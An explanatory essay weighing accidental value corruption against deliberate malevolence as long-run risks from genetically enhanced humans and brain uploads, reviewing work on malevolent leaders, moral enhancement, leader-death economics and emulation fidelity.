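# Accidental Value Corruption and Deliberate Malice in Enhanced and Uploaded Humans: Which Is the Greater Long-Run Risk?

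## Two ways enhanced and uploaded minds could end up with bad values

Human enhancement means any genetic, chemical or surgical change, or any implant, that raises a person's mental abilities well above what they would otherwise be. An upload, or brain emulation, is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Neither strong enhancement nor a human upload exists yet. Some people expect both, and think the resulting minds will have a large influence on the long-run future, partly because the earliest ones would have a head start. A founder, one of the first people to be uploaded or strongly enhanced, could leave copies or successors who shape events long afterwards. The fear is that a founder with bad values could lead to lock-in, a state in which certain values or rulers are so entrenched that later change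 is very unlikely.

A founder could end up with bad values in two ways. The procedure might unintentionally alter a decent person's motives, which is accidental corruption. Or the person might have been malevolent all along, and a procedure that works as intended gives them new powers. Malevolence means a lasting disposition to harm, exploit or dominate others. People have it to different degrees, and it is not a diagnosis. Psychologists measure it with four overlapping traits, the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (cold, calculating manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), psychopathy (callousness and lack of remorse) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain).

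No published work seems to compare these two dangers directly. The closest is an essay, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, which ranks malevolence and ideological fanaticism above other things that can spoil human values, such as bias, philosophical confusion and selfishness. (A long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps.) The essay does not list faulty scans or botched self-modification. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a January 2026 essay on human intelligence amplification, lists ways much cleverer people might make the world more dangerous. Some of these involve shifted values and others involve reckless characters, but the essay does not compare accident with malice. Neuroscientists who work on emulation mostly do not discuss the question. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the main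 technical survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say explicitly that they do not address personality preservation. Anyone making the comparison has to draw on separate work on malevolent leaders, enhancement, emulation and how values change over time.

### The routes, and what each one changes in a mind

Embryo selection starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A laboratory reads each embryo's genome and computes polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects to estimate a trait, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. Germline engineering would go further and grow a child from a cell whose genome contains far more IQ-raising variants than chance would supply. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay that favours this route, calculates that a genome ten standard deviations above average on existing scores should yield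 a person about 3.3 standard deviations above average in IQ, or some 50 points. This is because existing scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is about the square root of 0.12, or roughly one third. The main obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to set the cell's epigenomic state, the chemical marking that controls which genes are active, so that the cell develops into a healthy baby.

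Both of these methods act before there is anybody to ask, so no existing person's values change. Family, school and culture still shape the child's character as usual. The uncertainty is about what else comes with the chosen trait. Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) quotes the geneticist Susan Klugman, who says that parents selecting for blue eyes cannot tell whether they are also selecting for some disorder. Her worry was disease, but the same reasoning applies to temperament, and parents would wait years to see the effects. *HIA and X-risk part 2* explicitly excludes kindness, agreeableness and conscientiousness from its definition of intelligence, so a programme that succeeded by that definition could raise these traits, lower them or leave them unchanged.

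Changing an adult brain is different because there is an earlier self to compare with. One proposal is to edit IQ-raising variants into an adult's brain cells. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives two or three standard deviations as an optimistic ceiling on the gain, since many of the relevant genes have stopped working by adulthood, the learning windows of childhood have closed, and the edits would miss many cells. Another idea is to treat adults with signalling molecules that restore a childlike capacity to learn. If that worked, it might also loosen commitments formed in childhood, though this is a guess about a treatment that does not exist.

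Implants would add connections between distant areas of one brain or between two people's brains. Present devices provide fewer than 10,000 connections, but a large effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million. Electrodes also tend to kill the neurons around them. If two people's brains were linked, each person's impulses could become part of the other's deliberation.

Uploading replaces the whole brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, divides the work into two parts. The first is scanning the brain to record which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, so at roughly 100 bits per synapse the record would take up around two petabytes. The practical scanning methods all work on dead, preserved tissue, so the original brain does not survive. The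 second part is finding the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over hours and days as a person learns. If those rules are slightly wrong, the upload could be recognisable as the original person but have an altered personality.

Zanichelli and colleagues use an example to distinguish an upload, or emulation, from a simulation that merely sounds like the person. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits, it will probably make one up. An emulation reproduces the causal processes inside the brain, so it would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The distinction matters for values too, because a good imitation of a kind person's conversation is poor evidence of what the program will do in a situation the person never wrote about.

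A running upload is software. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* counts this as the attraction of uploading, because engineers could read every internal state, make copies, and test one adjustment against another. The same access would let uploaded people edit their own motives far more directly than any drug allows, and it would let other people edit those motives too.

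### Where embryo selection and brain emulation stand in late 2026

Embryo selection is the only one of these routes already on sale. In May 2026 Michigan Public reported that it costs up to $50,000, plus IVF. The companies reported scoring thousands of embryos, with dozens of babies born, possibly hundreds. One company, Nucleus Genomics, projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's November article *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, choosing the highest would gain about seven points over choosing at random, and only if the scores are accurate. Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, says the evidence does not support their accuracy, least of all for IQ, while Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, describes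 scientists as divided. Live Science (2026) noted that Britain, Germany and France ban the practice, with loopholes. Demand may not be the limit. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reported a study of Americans in which 61% were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. Seven points is far below the 30 to 50 that *HIA and X-risk part 2* classes as strong amplification. In the discussion under that essay, its author guesses that germline methods could technically reach that range in five to ten years with $200 million to $1 billion, after which the children would still have to grow up. A commenter guesses about fifty years.

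Brain emulation has reached the fruit fly, in a limited sense. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a software copy of a fly's 139,255 neurons driving a simulated body. It walks and grooms itself but, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), cannot form a memory. In September *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, and hobbyists soon had it playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied that "we have not uploaded flies". His *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) explains that a wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but omits their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell. The simplest fly model gave every neuron identical settings. For humans, the largest piece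 of brain mapped at synapse level is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to the survey team's own summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

In his roadmap for the field, *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, a co-author of that survey, estimates that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, with an error of 20 to 50 years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes this estimate and broadly agrees, but adds that it seems to describe a generic brain that cannot learn, not a copy of a particular person. Even with superhuman AI doing the intellectual work, the memo expects the physical steps to take at least six months, and more realistically over a year. Each upload would then cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. At that price there would be few uploads at first, so it would matter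 more who they are.

### Sorting cases by the cause of the motive

A motive's aim is separate from its origin. An accident can produce a cruel mind, and a kind person who means well can edit themselves into someone dangerous. Most possibilities fall into four cases.

| Case | What the mind ends up wanting | Where the motive came from | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sadist's upload, faithful in every detail | Other people's pain | The sadist's character before the scan | Malevolence |
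| A scanning fault that removes empathy | The old goals, with no concern for who gets hurt | An error that nobody wanted | Accidental corruption |
| A sincere self-editor who overshoots | One good thing, at any cost to the rest | A well-meant edit with an unwanted result | Accidental corruption |
| An attacker who rewrites someone else's upload | Whatever suits the attacker, such as obedience | The attacker's wish to exploit or dominate | Malevolence |

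Throughout the comparison, the cause of the harmful motive determines how a case is classified. A case usually counts as deliberate malice if the motive would still exist had everything gone as the people involved intended, and as accidental corruption if it would not. The sadist and the attacker are therefore cases of malice, since both got what they wanted, while the person with the damaged scan and the self-editor are cases of accidental corruption.

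Sorting cases by the content of the bad values would give different totals. The upload without empathy might score as high on psychopathy as a lifelong psychopath, and the difference between them wouldn't matter to their victims. But the two cases call for different precautions. Screening candidates' characters beforehand could have caught the lifelong psychopath but would have passed the other person, because the defect arose later, in the machine. Testing the scanning procedure could have caught that defect but would have missed the lifelong psychopath.

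The self-editor needs more explanation because the edit was deliberate. A relief worker whose distress at suffering has become disabling might turn it down to keep working. If the adjustment goes too far and the worker then finds it easy to abandon people who are slow to evacuate, the case is an accident, because the worker did not choose that indifference. Somebody who deleted their empathy to swindle people without qualms would count as malevolent. Negligence also counts as accidental. A firm that skips its tests to save money is to blame for what follows, but it did not want its customers to become callous.

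Value corruption is any change for the worse, by a stated standard, in what a person is motivated to pursue. It can be deliberate, as when an attacker alters an upload's values. Such attacks add to the danger from malevolent people, even if the upload who then does the harm was harmless before.

Two kinds of case are hard to classify as either accident or malevolence: the fanatic who has no taste for cruelty but does terrible things out of conviction, and the founder who behaves well for ten years and then becomes a tyrant. The founder's case is an accident if power changed the founder's motives without anyone intending it, but malevolence if power only made it possible to act on an old wish. These two histories can look the same from outside, so a fair number of real cases would probably stay in dispute.

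### Four standards for calling a change corruption

Everyone's values change, and much of the change is welcome. Value drift is gradual change in values over time, for better or worse. (*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* instead uses the phrase for the creation of a human-like mind with distorted or alien values.) Corruption is a change for the worse, and there are at least four ways to support the claim that a change was for the worse.

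The simplest test for corruption is whether the person would have rejected the change before it happened. This matches the ordinary fear of losing oneself, and it is practical because a clinic could ask people before the scan. It is also very conservative. Many people at twenty would reject what they will believe at fifty, and the test would count a slave-owner's later conversion to abolitionism as corruption if he would have rejected it beforehand.

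Ideal reflection replaces the actual earlier self with an improved one, the same person with better information, plenty of time and no pressure from others. By this standard, the slave-owner's conversion isn't corruption if he would have reached his new view by thinking. The reflection has to start from the person as they were before the change, because someone who has lost all empathy through a fault could reflect for a century and find nothing missing. Reflection can also lead to bad values. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* holds that some people with strongly malevolent traits endorse them on reflection and see empathy as weakness, while others would remove theirs if they could. The essay gives no figure for either group.

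Under a standard of legitimate process, whether a change in values is corrupt depends on how it came about, not on what the new values are. A change is corrupt if it results from force, deceit, tampering or malfunction, but not if it results from argument, experience or informed choice. The main advantage of this standard is that people who disagree about ethics can still agree on it. Its drawback is that someone who knowingly and freely chooses to become cruel does not count as corrupted.

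Finally, a change might count as corruption because it moves a person away from moral truth. This definition comes closest to what most people mean when they call someone corrupt. It assumes that there is a moral truth, and we can apply it only if we know roughly what that truth is. A commenter in the discussion *How to prevent "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* observed that "one ethical system's corruption is another ethical system's improvement".

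Suppose a man enjoys hurting people and would still approve of it however long he thought about it. He has himself uploaded, and a scanning fault gives the upload ordinary human empathy. This is corruption by three of the four standards, because his earlier self would have been disgusted by the change, his idealised self would reject it, and a malfunction caused it. But the people around him are much better off, and on any ordinary view of cruelty the change is an improvement by the fourth standard, moral truth. If he had never examined his cruelty but would have regretted it on reflection, the change would not be corruption by the standard of ideal reflection, though his actual earlier self would still have refused it. If he had instead gained his empathy through years of therapy that he entered freely, the process would have been legitimate, whatever his earlier self would have thought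 of the outcome.

The changes that matter for the long-run risk are those that leave a mind more willing to harm or dominate others, and the man in the example became less willing. Counting every change that an earlier self would have rejected would therefore overstate the danger from accidents. Engineers who build emulations use a different standard, fidelity to the original, and by that standard an unaltered upload of a sadist is a complete success. These standards are harder to apply to embryo selection, because there is no earlier self to consult and the child cannot consent. Any reflection has to be done by the adult whom the selection helped to produce.

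## The case that malevolent people are the greater danger

The fear of malevolent founders rests mainly on the history of dictators. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that people like Hitler, Stalin and Mao would do far more lasting damage with access to uploading or genetic enhancement. The people they worry about have at least some highly elevated Dark Tetrad traits, and might enjoy watching torture or might kill old friends to secure their position. Althaus and Baumann do not compare this danger with accidental corruption, and they concede that incompetence, indifference and failures to coordinate cause many of the world's biggest problems.

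### From dictators to founders

Althaus and Baumann first argue that malevolent people may be more likely than others to gain power. Narcissism and Machiavellianism often come with an obsession with status and control, so people with these traits try harder to reach high office. The traits may also help them get there. Where rivals compete for power through betrayal and murder, anyone reluctant to do either is at a serious disadvantage. Althaus and Baumann cite studies suggesting that malevolent people are over-represented among business, military and political leaders, though they say only that this "might" be so.

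Once in power, such people have done enormous harm. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were directly involved in several of history's worst atrocities, and all three took a personal interest in cruelty. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. Hitler had the executions of the 1944 plotters filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly. This cruelty served no obvious political purpose, so it is some evidence about the men's characters as well as their policies.

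Malevolent leaders could also do damage that outlasts them. Althaus and Baumann expect such leaders to spread extremist ideologies, raise the risk of great-power war, take reckless gambles in a crisis, make threats more readily and compromise less. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence for these wider effects fairly weak and say they are "only somewhat confident" in the connections.

New technology would remove limits that tyrants have so far faced, the most reliable of which is death. Stalin, Mao and Franco all held power until they died of natural causes, and their successors loosened each regime. An uploaded dictator would not age. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with mind uploading and an obedient advanced AI. They conclude that such a ruler could make a worldwide dictatorship permanent, with nobody left to restrain any sadism, and that this might be worse than extinction.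 An upload might also need fewer accomplices. Tyrants have always depended on generals, police and clerks, who can desert, but copies of an uploaded tyrant could fill many of those posts. Copies of a treacherous person might well turn against one another, however.

Althaus and Baumann single out the first uploads because many later uploads could descend from them. They draw on *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson describes a world where emulations outcompete biological workers and come to dominate the economy. Suppose a million uploads descended in equal numbers from ten scanned people. If one of the ten was malevolent, that person would account for a hundred thousand uploads, whereas a malevolent biological worker would be only one person in a workforce of a million. Althaus and Baumann therefore want projects to screen candidates before scanning anyone. They add that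 screening would not guarantee a good outcome, because competition could later favour ruthless uploads even if none of the people first scanned was malevolent.

Althaus and Baumann worry about highly intelligent enhanced people because they would probably hold a disproportionate share of influential positions, and because intelligence helps a malevolent person avoid exposure. The Psychopathy Checklist, a widely used measure, has two factors. The first covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the second covers impulsiveness, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that someone who is cruel and manipulative but has good self-control is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both factors, because impulsive people get caught. An enhancement that improved planning and self-control without reducing callousness could therefore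 turn a petty criminal into a plausible candidate for high office. They think the risks from extremely intelligent sadists and psychopaths would outweigh any plausible benefit.

The argument has had some influence among people who rank global problems. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a topic page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, reports that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours rates the subject a "potential highest priority area". The page treats malevolence as something that makes many other dangers worse, not as a separate danger. This makes the total harm from malevolence hard to measure, because a war that a malevolent leader made more likely will usually be classified as a war and not as a case of malevolence.

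### Why a very small minority might be enough

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raise a similar worry that does not depend on dictators. Their 2008 argument has five steps, which Harris (2010), one of its main critics, quotes in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. First, causing great harm is much easier than doing equal good. Second, science keeps giving small groups and single individuals the means to harm millions, and cognitive enhancement would speed science up. Third, even if only a tiny fraction of people want to use those means, a very large population will contain some of them. Fourth, moral enhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes or other treatments that improve people's motives, is not yet strong enough to prevent this and will not be soon. Fifth, scientific progress is therefore in one respect a change for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem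 until moral enhancement arrives.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, that doing great harm is easier than doing equally great good. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, point out that almost anyone with a car could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, while most people never have the chance to save that many. They explain this by comparing a life to a house of cards. A living body depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them is enough to end the life, whereas preserving it requires keeping all of them in place. The same reasoning applies to a whole planet. A nuclear power could perhaps make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, which they call Ultimate Harm, but nobody could ensure that worthwhile life continues for ever.

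Suppose that one person in 100,000 would cause a catastrophe if they had the means. If 1,000 people have the means, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.01. If enhancement raises the number of able people to 1,000,000, the expected number rises to 10, and the chance that there is at least one such person rises from about 1% to nearly 100%. Moral enhancement that halved the rate of willingness would still leave an expected 5 such people. To bring the expected number back to 0.01, it would have to cut the rate a thousandfold, to one person in 100 million.

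The calculation assumes that the able people are separate individuals, but uploads might be copies of one person. Copies share that person's character, at least at first.

| Minds with the means | Separate people they come from | Expected number willing and able | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | About 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 uploads | 10 founders | 10 | 0.01% |

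With ten founders, the expected number of malevolent uploads is still 10, but there is a 0.01% chance of 100,000 and a 99.99% chance of none. Uploading from a few founders would therefore be much less likely to produce any malevolent people than wide enhancement would, but the outcome would be much worse if it did. The table's figures also depend on founders being a random sample of humanity, an assumption Althaus and Baumann reject. If malevolent people were so good at becoming founders that one founder in 1,000 was malevolent, the chance of at least one among ten would be about 1%, and the expected number of malevolent uploads would be 1,000.

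Part of the danger that Persson and Savulescu describe is that decent scientists, made cleverer by enhancement, could invent a weapon that a malevolent unenhanced person then uses. That would count as deliberate malice, but screening founders would not prevent it, because the malevolent person is not enhanced.

### Defenders, blunderers and the easiness of harm

Harris, a bioethicist, thinks it is false that doing harm is easier than doing good. In December 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa tackled a man who was trying to set off a bomb on a plane carrying 290 people, and probably saved everyone on board in moments. Vaccines save far more people, and the eradication of smallpox still saves lives every year. Persson and Savulescu reply that hardly anyone is ever in Schuringa's position, because somebody else has to create the threat first. The World Health Organization's smallpox eradication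 campaign ran from 1967 to 1977 and had to cover every country, while spreading a disease takes far less knowledge and organisation than stopping it.

Persson and Savulescu seem right about what one person can do alone. Harris's examples are better evidence about what institutions can do, and enhancement would strengthen institutions too. In the example above, a million able people include about ten who would cause a catastrophe and 999,990 who would not, many of whom could work on detection, vaccines and policing. Whether they would succeed depends on the kind of defence. If each of the ten makes one attempt and defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. Defenders would have to stop 99.9% of attempts to restore the 1% risk that the smaller group posed with no defence. But for some defences, the number of attackers does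 not matter. A vaccine that already protects everybody against a disease stops every attack that uses it.

Harris objects that delay also does harm, because people go on dying of things that faster science could have prevented while the world waits for moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu had compared further scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton answers that the gains are small only for people who already live well, and that delay could threaten human survival because cleverer scientists might be needed to deal with climate change. She adds that moral enhancement would itself require a great deal of new science. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that putting moral enhancement first could hold back its development.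 Persson and Savulescu say they never asked anyone to halt cognitive enhancement. They want both kinds of enhancement pursued, with some of the faster science directed towards improving motives.

Harris's other objection is that if great harm is easy to do, it is also easy to do by mistake. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots, and that someone merely incompetent could cause a disaster. Persson and Savulescu accept this, but say they had claimed only that moral improvement was necessary to remove the danger, not that it was sufficient.

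In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill takes comfort from the fact that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do bad things just because they are bad. Persson and Savulescu grant this in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), which takes their earlier argument further, but they still expect serious harm. They argue that people seeking advantages for themselves and those close to them will harm others as a means or a side effect, and that there are more ways for a mistake to make things worse than better. MacAskill's observation is mainly evidence against sadism, and a person who exploits or dominates others for wealth or power is still malevolent even without valuing their suffering. However, the 2024 argument supports the case against malevolent people less than the 2008 one did, because the ease of causing harm multiplies the damage from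 accidents in the same way and so can no longer show that malice is the *greater* danger.

### Whether improving people's morals would help

Persson and Savulescu would respond to a dangerous minority by strengthening everybody's altruism and sense of justice. Harris doubts that any treatment could be precise enough, because a drug that weakened hatred of a racial group might also weaken a strong aversion to someone who has tortured a friend, and that aversion may be part of having morals. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a review of research on altering moral behaviour with mild currents or magnetic pulses, warns that raising empathy may lead people to treat their own group better and to retaliate more harshly against outsiders. Stimulation affects particular capacities that contribute to moral behaviour, and there seems to be no single capacity that could be strengthened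 to improve moral behaviour as a whole.

A treatment intended to make people kinder that instead made them more vengeful would be a case of accidental corruption. Moral enhancement, the main remedy for malevolence, could therefore increase the risk of accidental corruption, and a compulsory programme would increase it for everybody at once. Carter and Gordon (2014), in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, raise the further difficulty that cognitive and moral enhancement may not be separable. If understanding other people's situations is partly an intellectual skill, a policy of improving morals before intelligence is hard even to state.

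Another dispute is about whether moral enhancement would take away freedom. Harris holds that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot avoid doing, and he would rather keep the freedom to do wrong than trade it for survival. Persson and Savulescu reply that enhanced people would still be free, whichever view of free will is right. If people can be free even when causes fully determine their choices, then morally enhanced people would be as free as today's most virtuous people, who also find some acts unthinkable. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines a choice, then no treatment could determine it either, and enhanced people would keep the ability to do wrong. This is a good answer to the worry about free will, but it does not address who would be in charge.

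In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with their choices at will, even if that power is never used. Persson and Savulescu had imagined a "God machine" that steps in only when somebody is about to do something seriously immoral. Sparrow argues that even people who never trigger the machine could be unfree, because those who run it hold power over them. He also expects real technologies for shaping behaviour to do more harm than good. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014) adds that the people who design such a programme would share everyone else's moral defects. Both objections turn the malevolence argument against its proposed cure. If malevolent people seek power and often get it, they would want control of any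 technology for changing other people's motives.

### Did the dictators' characters cause the atrocities?

All of this matters less if dictators' personalities were not a major cause of mass killing. Many historians and social scientists would regard personality as secondary to ideology, weak institutions and political collapse. Althaus and Baumann concede that fascism, violent communism and fundamentalist religion have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individuals' personalities, and could pose greater risks in future. One of their reasons for concentrating on personality anyway is that tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for stable government. That may be a good reason for a donor to prefer the neglected problem, but it is not evidence about what caused the atrocities.

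Althaus and Baumann also cite surveys in which people with higher Dark Tetrad scores are more inclined towards political extremism and more willing to endorse violence for political ends. Some of the harm that historians attribute to ideology may therefore have begun with the sort of person the ideology attracted. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but did far less harm, which suggests that an ideology leaves its leaders some choice. However, both men inherited a settled state and a party that had itself suffered under Stalin, which gave their colleagues strong reasons to prevent another terror. Finally, psychopathy strongly predicts individual murder, including planned murder, and Althaus and Baumann think it would be odd if it played no part in murder on a larger scale. But a dictator kills through thousands of subordinates, most of whom are not psychopaths,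 so the analogy applies better to the person who gives the orders than to the people who carry them out.

Judging the personalities of dead leaders is a separate problem, because historians already know what Stalin did when they describe what he was like. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge in a note that biographers may notice signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm but overlook the same signs in leaders who did more good. If so, some of the correlation between malevolence and atrocity comes from inferring character from deeds. Opinions from the time are not much help. Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long, Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements, and Churchill, who had noticed Chamberlain's mistake, made a similar one about Stalin. Althaus and Baumann take such cases to show how well malevolent people can hide, but they also show how little evidence of the leaders'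 characters there was apart from their later actions. A convincing test would need personality ratings from before each leader took power, made by people who did not know the outcome, for harmless leaders as well as murderous ones.

### What happens when a leader dies unexpectedly

Economists have tested a narrower question, whether it matters who leads a country. Simply comparing leaders would not answer it, because economic conditions affect whether leaders stay in office. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths is close to random. They excluded assassinations, which might be a response to events. They found 57 usable deaths among leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and for each they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with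 the five years after.

Growth varies from year to year anyway, so Jones and Olken tested whether it changed more at these deaths than chance would produce. They squared each change in growth, divided it by the normal variation for that country, and averaged the results into a statistic called J. If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1. It was 1.312, meaning the changes varied about 31% more than usual. The evidence was borderline in their main test (p = 0.057) and clearer in a test based only on how each change ranked among others in the same country (p = 0.017). When they repeated the tests with false dates five or six years before the real deaths, the effect disappeared, as it should have.

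The size of the effect follows from J. If one leader's quality is unrelated to the next one's, then

θ = σ √((J − 1) / T)

where θ is the change in yearly growth that comes from a leader one standard deviation better, σ is the usual standard deviation of growth (0.060) and T is the number of years on each side (5). This gives about 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. For the 29 autocrats in the sample the figure was 2.1 points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats the effect was particularly strong where there were no political parties, and stronger where there was no legislature. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who had made it a one-party communist state, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

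Later researchers have disagreed about whether autocrats affect growth more than democratic leaders do. Easterly and Pennings, who estimated each leader's contribution to growth separately, found that leaders in non-democracies were no more likely to have a statistically significant effect than leaders in democracies. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, instead measured how well the leader's identity accounted for a country's growth, then shuffled the order in which the leaders had served and checked how often the shuffled order fitted the growth record as well as the real one. They found that leaders affect their economies, and more so in autocracies.

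European monarchs provide a longer record. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) examines how rulers' ability affected their states. Royal families married their relatives for centuries, which lowered some rulers' ability more or less at random, and the crown passed to the heir regardless of talent. The sample was 331 monarchs in 13 states between 990 and 1800, according to *Do Leaders Matter?*, an NBER digest of the study. A ruler one standard deviation more able raised a measure of the state's performance by 0.7 standard deviations. In the study, ability no longer made a difference where parliaments checked the monarch.

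These studies are strong evidence that leaders are not interchangeable, but they do not show that malevolence causes atrocities, because none of them measured malevolence. Jones and Olken found no change in armed conflict after a leader's death, though wars are rare enough that a sample of 57 deaths might have been too small to reveal an effect. Growth did not change on average either. Some countries lost a disastrous ruler and others lost a good one, and Jones and Olken note that institutions strong enough to stop Machel might also have stopped Deng Xiaoping's reforms in China. The finding about constraints is probably the most relevant to enhanced and uploaded founders. A single founder's values would matter most where nobody could overrule them, whether the founder was malevolent or had values changed by a faulty scan.

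Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, so some of history's dictators may have been cases of accidental corruption rather than malice. But malevolent traits are relatively stable over a lifetime, which suggests that much of a dictator's character was there before he took power. If power steadily made rulers worse, the length of a leader's rule might predict how economic growth changed after the leader's death. Jones and Olken checked for this relationship and found none. However, an economy can grow while its ruler becomes more cruel, so growth figures cannot show how many tyrants were malevolent before they had power.

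## The case that accidental change is the greater danger

The main reason to think accidents are the greater danger is that a faulty procedure or an unfamiliar situation could change anybody's motives, whereas a malevolent founder has to come from a small minority of people. Nobody seems to have argued the case in full. Its parts come mostly from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification. Benson-Tilsen nevertheless says in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that he will probably keep working on enhancement, which he expects to lower the risk of catastrophe from AI.

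### Faults in the copy

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen argues that uploading is much more likely than the other methods to distort a person's values. The structures beneath the cortex have more to do with a person's values than the cortex does. They are also physiologically more varied, so modelling them accurately would take substantially more research. A rushed project could therefore model a person's reasoning well but their values poorly.

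The team would copy whatever the scan recorded, then fill the gaps by adjusting the rest until the program worked. Processes in neurons that last more than about five seconds are a likely gap, because thinking depends on them and researchers know little about them. Childhood normally shapes such details, but here trial and error would set them. The team might require the upload to hold a conversation, recall its past and solve problems. If ten settings of the unknown quantities pass those tests, and only one also reproduces the original person's concern for others, nothing in the procedure favours that one.

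Many faults in an upload would be obvious. An upload without drives might do nothing at all, and one with violent mood swings would alarm its makers. A fault that weakens concern for others but leaves ability intact is more dangerous, because a team that adjusts the upload for performance would have no reason to remove it. This is all inference, since there is no human upload to check it against. The danger would be smaller if concern for others and general competence turned out to depend on the same circuits, because a fault would then damage both and ordinary tests would reveal it.

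A fault in the procedure could also affect every founder at once. Malevolence is unlikely to do that, because the characters of separately chosen founders are independent of one another. Even if one founder in 1,000 were malevolent, there would be practically no chance that all ten were. But a fault in the general rules for how simulated neurons behave would be present in all ten uploads. If there is a 1% chance of such a fault, there is a 1% chance that every founder is affected, and scanning more people does not reduce it.

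### Raising only what a test can measure

Genetic routes start from a normal human brain, which is one reason Benson-Tilsen prefers them. Their weakness is the choice of which traits to raise. *HIA and X-risk part 2* says that intelligence in practice means whatever people can measure fairly easily, chiefly IQ, and admits that raising only the measurable traits might be distorting. The essay compares the result to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Wisdom may be one of the traits neglected because they are hard to measure. A commenter under the essay wants a wisdom test to use alongside the IQ test, but notes that none exists.

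Enhancement can also change traits that nobody selects for. If the gene variants that raise IQ tend to lower some other trait, choosing embryos or editing cells for IQ will lower that trait too. The expected change is roughly the genetic correlation between the two traits multiplied by the gain in IQ, with both changes in standard deviations. If germline engineering raised IQ by the estimated 3.3 standard deviations, and the correlation with kindness were −0.1, average kindness would fall by a third of a standard deviation. Few people would notice that in any one child, but the share of people more than three standard deviations below today's average would nearly triple, from about 0.13% to 0.38%. If the correlation were +0.1, that share would shrink instead. The genetic evidence on whether the correlation is positive or negative is covered with the other evidence from people today.

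There is also a general reason to expect hidden drawbacks, which *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls Algernon's law. If evolution could have made a change to the human brain and did not, the change probably did nothing for reproduction or harmed it. If greater intelligence would otherwise have been an advantage, any change that raises it was either out of evolution's reach or came with some drawback. That drawback might have nothing to do with character. For example, the brain might use more energy, which hardly matters to people with plenty of food, and Benson-Tilsen lists several such ways around the law. The law is therefore a reason to look for side effects, but we can't infer from it whether they would make people worse.

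### Power and circumstances outside ordinary experience

Even a perfect copy of a decent person could go wrong in a strange enough situation. Machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn from examples, often fail on inputs unlike those examples, a problem researchers call distributional shift. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has searched for because they cause errors. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults. People acquire their moral reactions in a narrow range of circumstances, and Dai suspects that these reactions are sensible only within a small set of situations with no clear boundary, and that people would often behave badly outside it.

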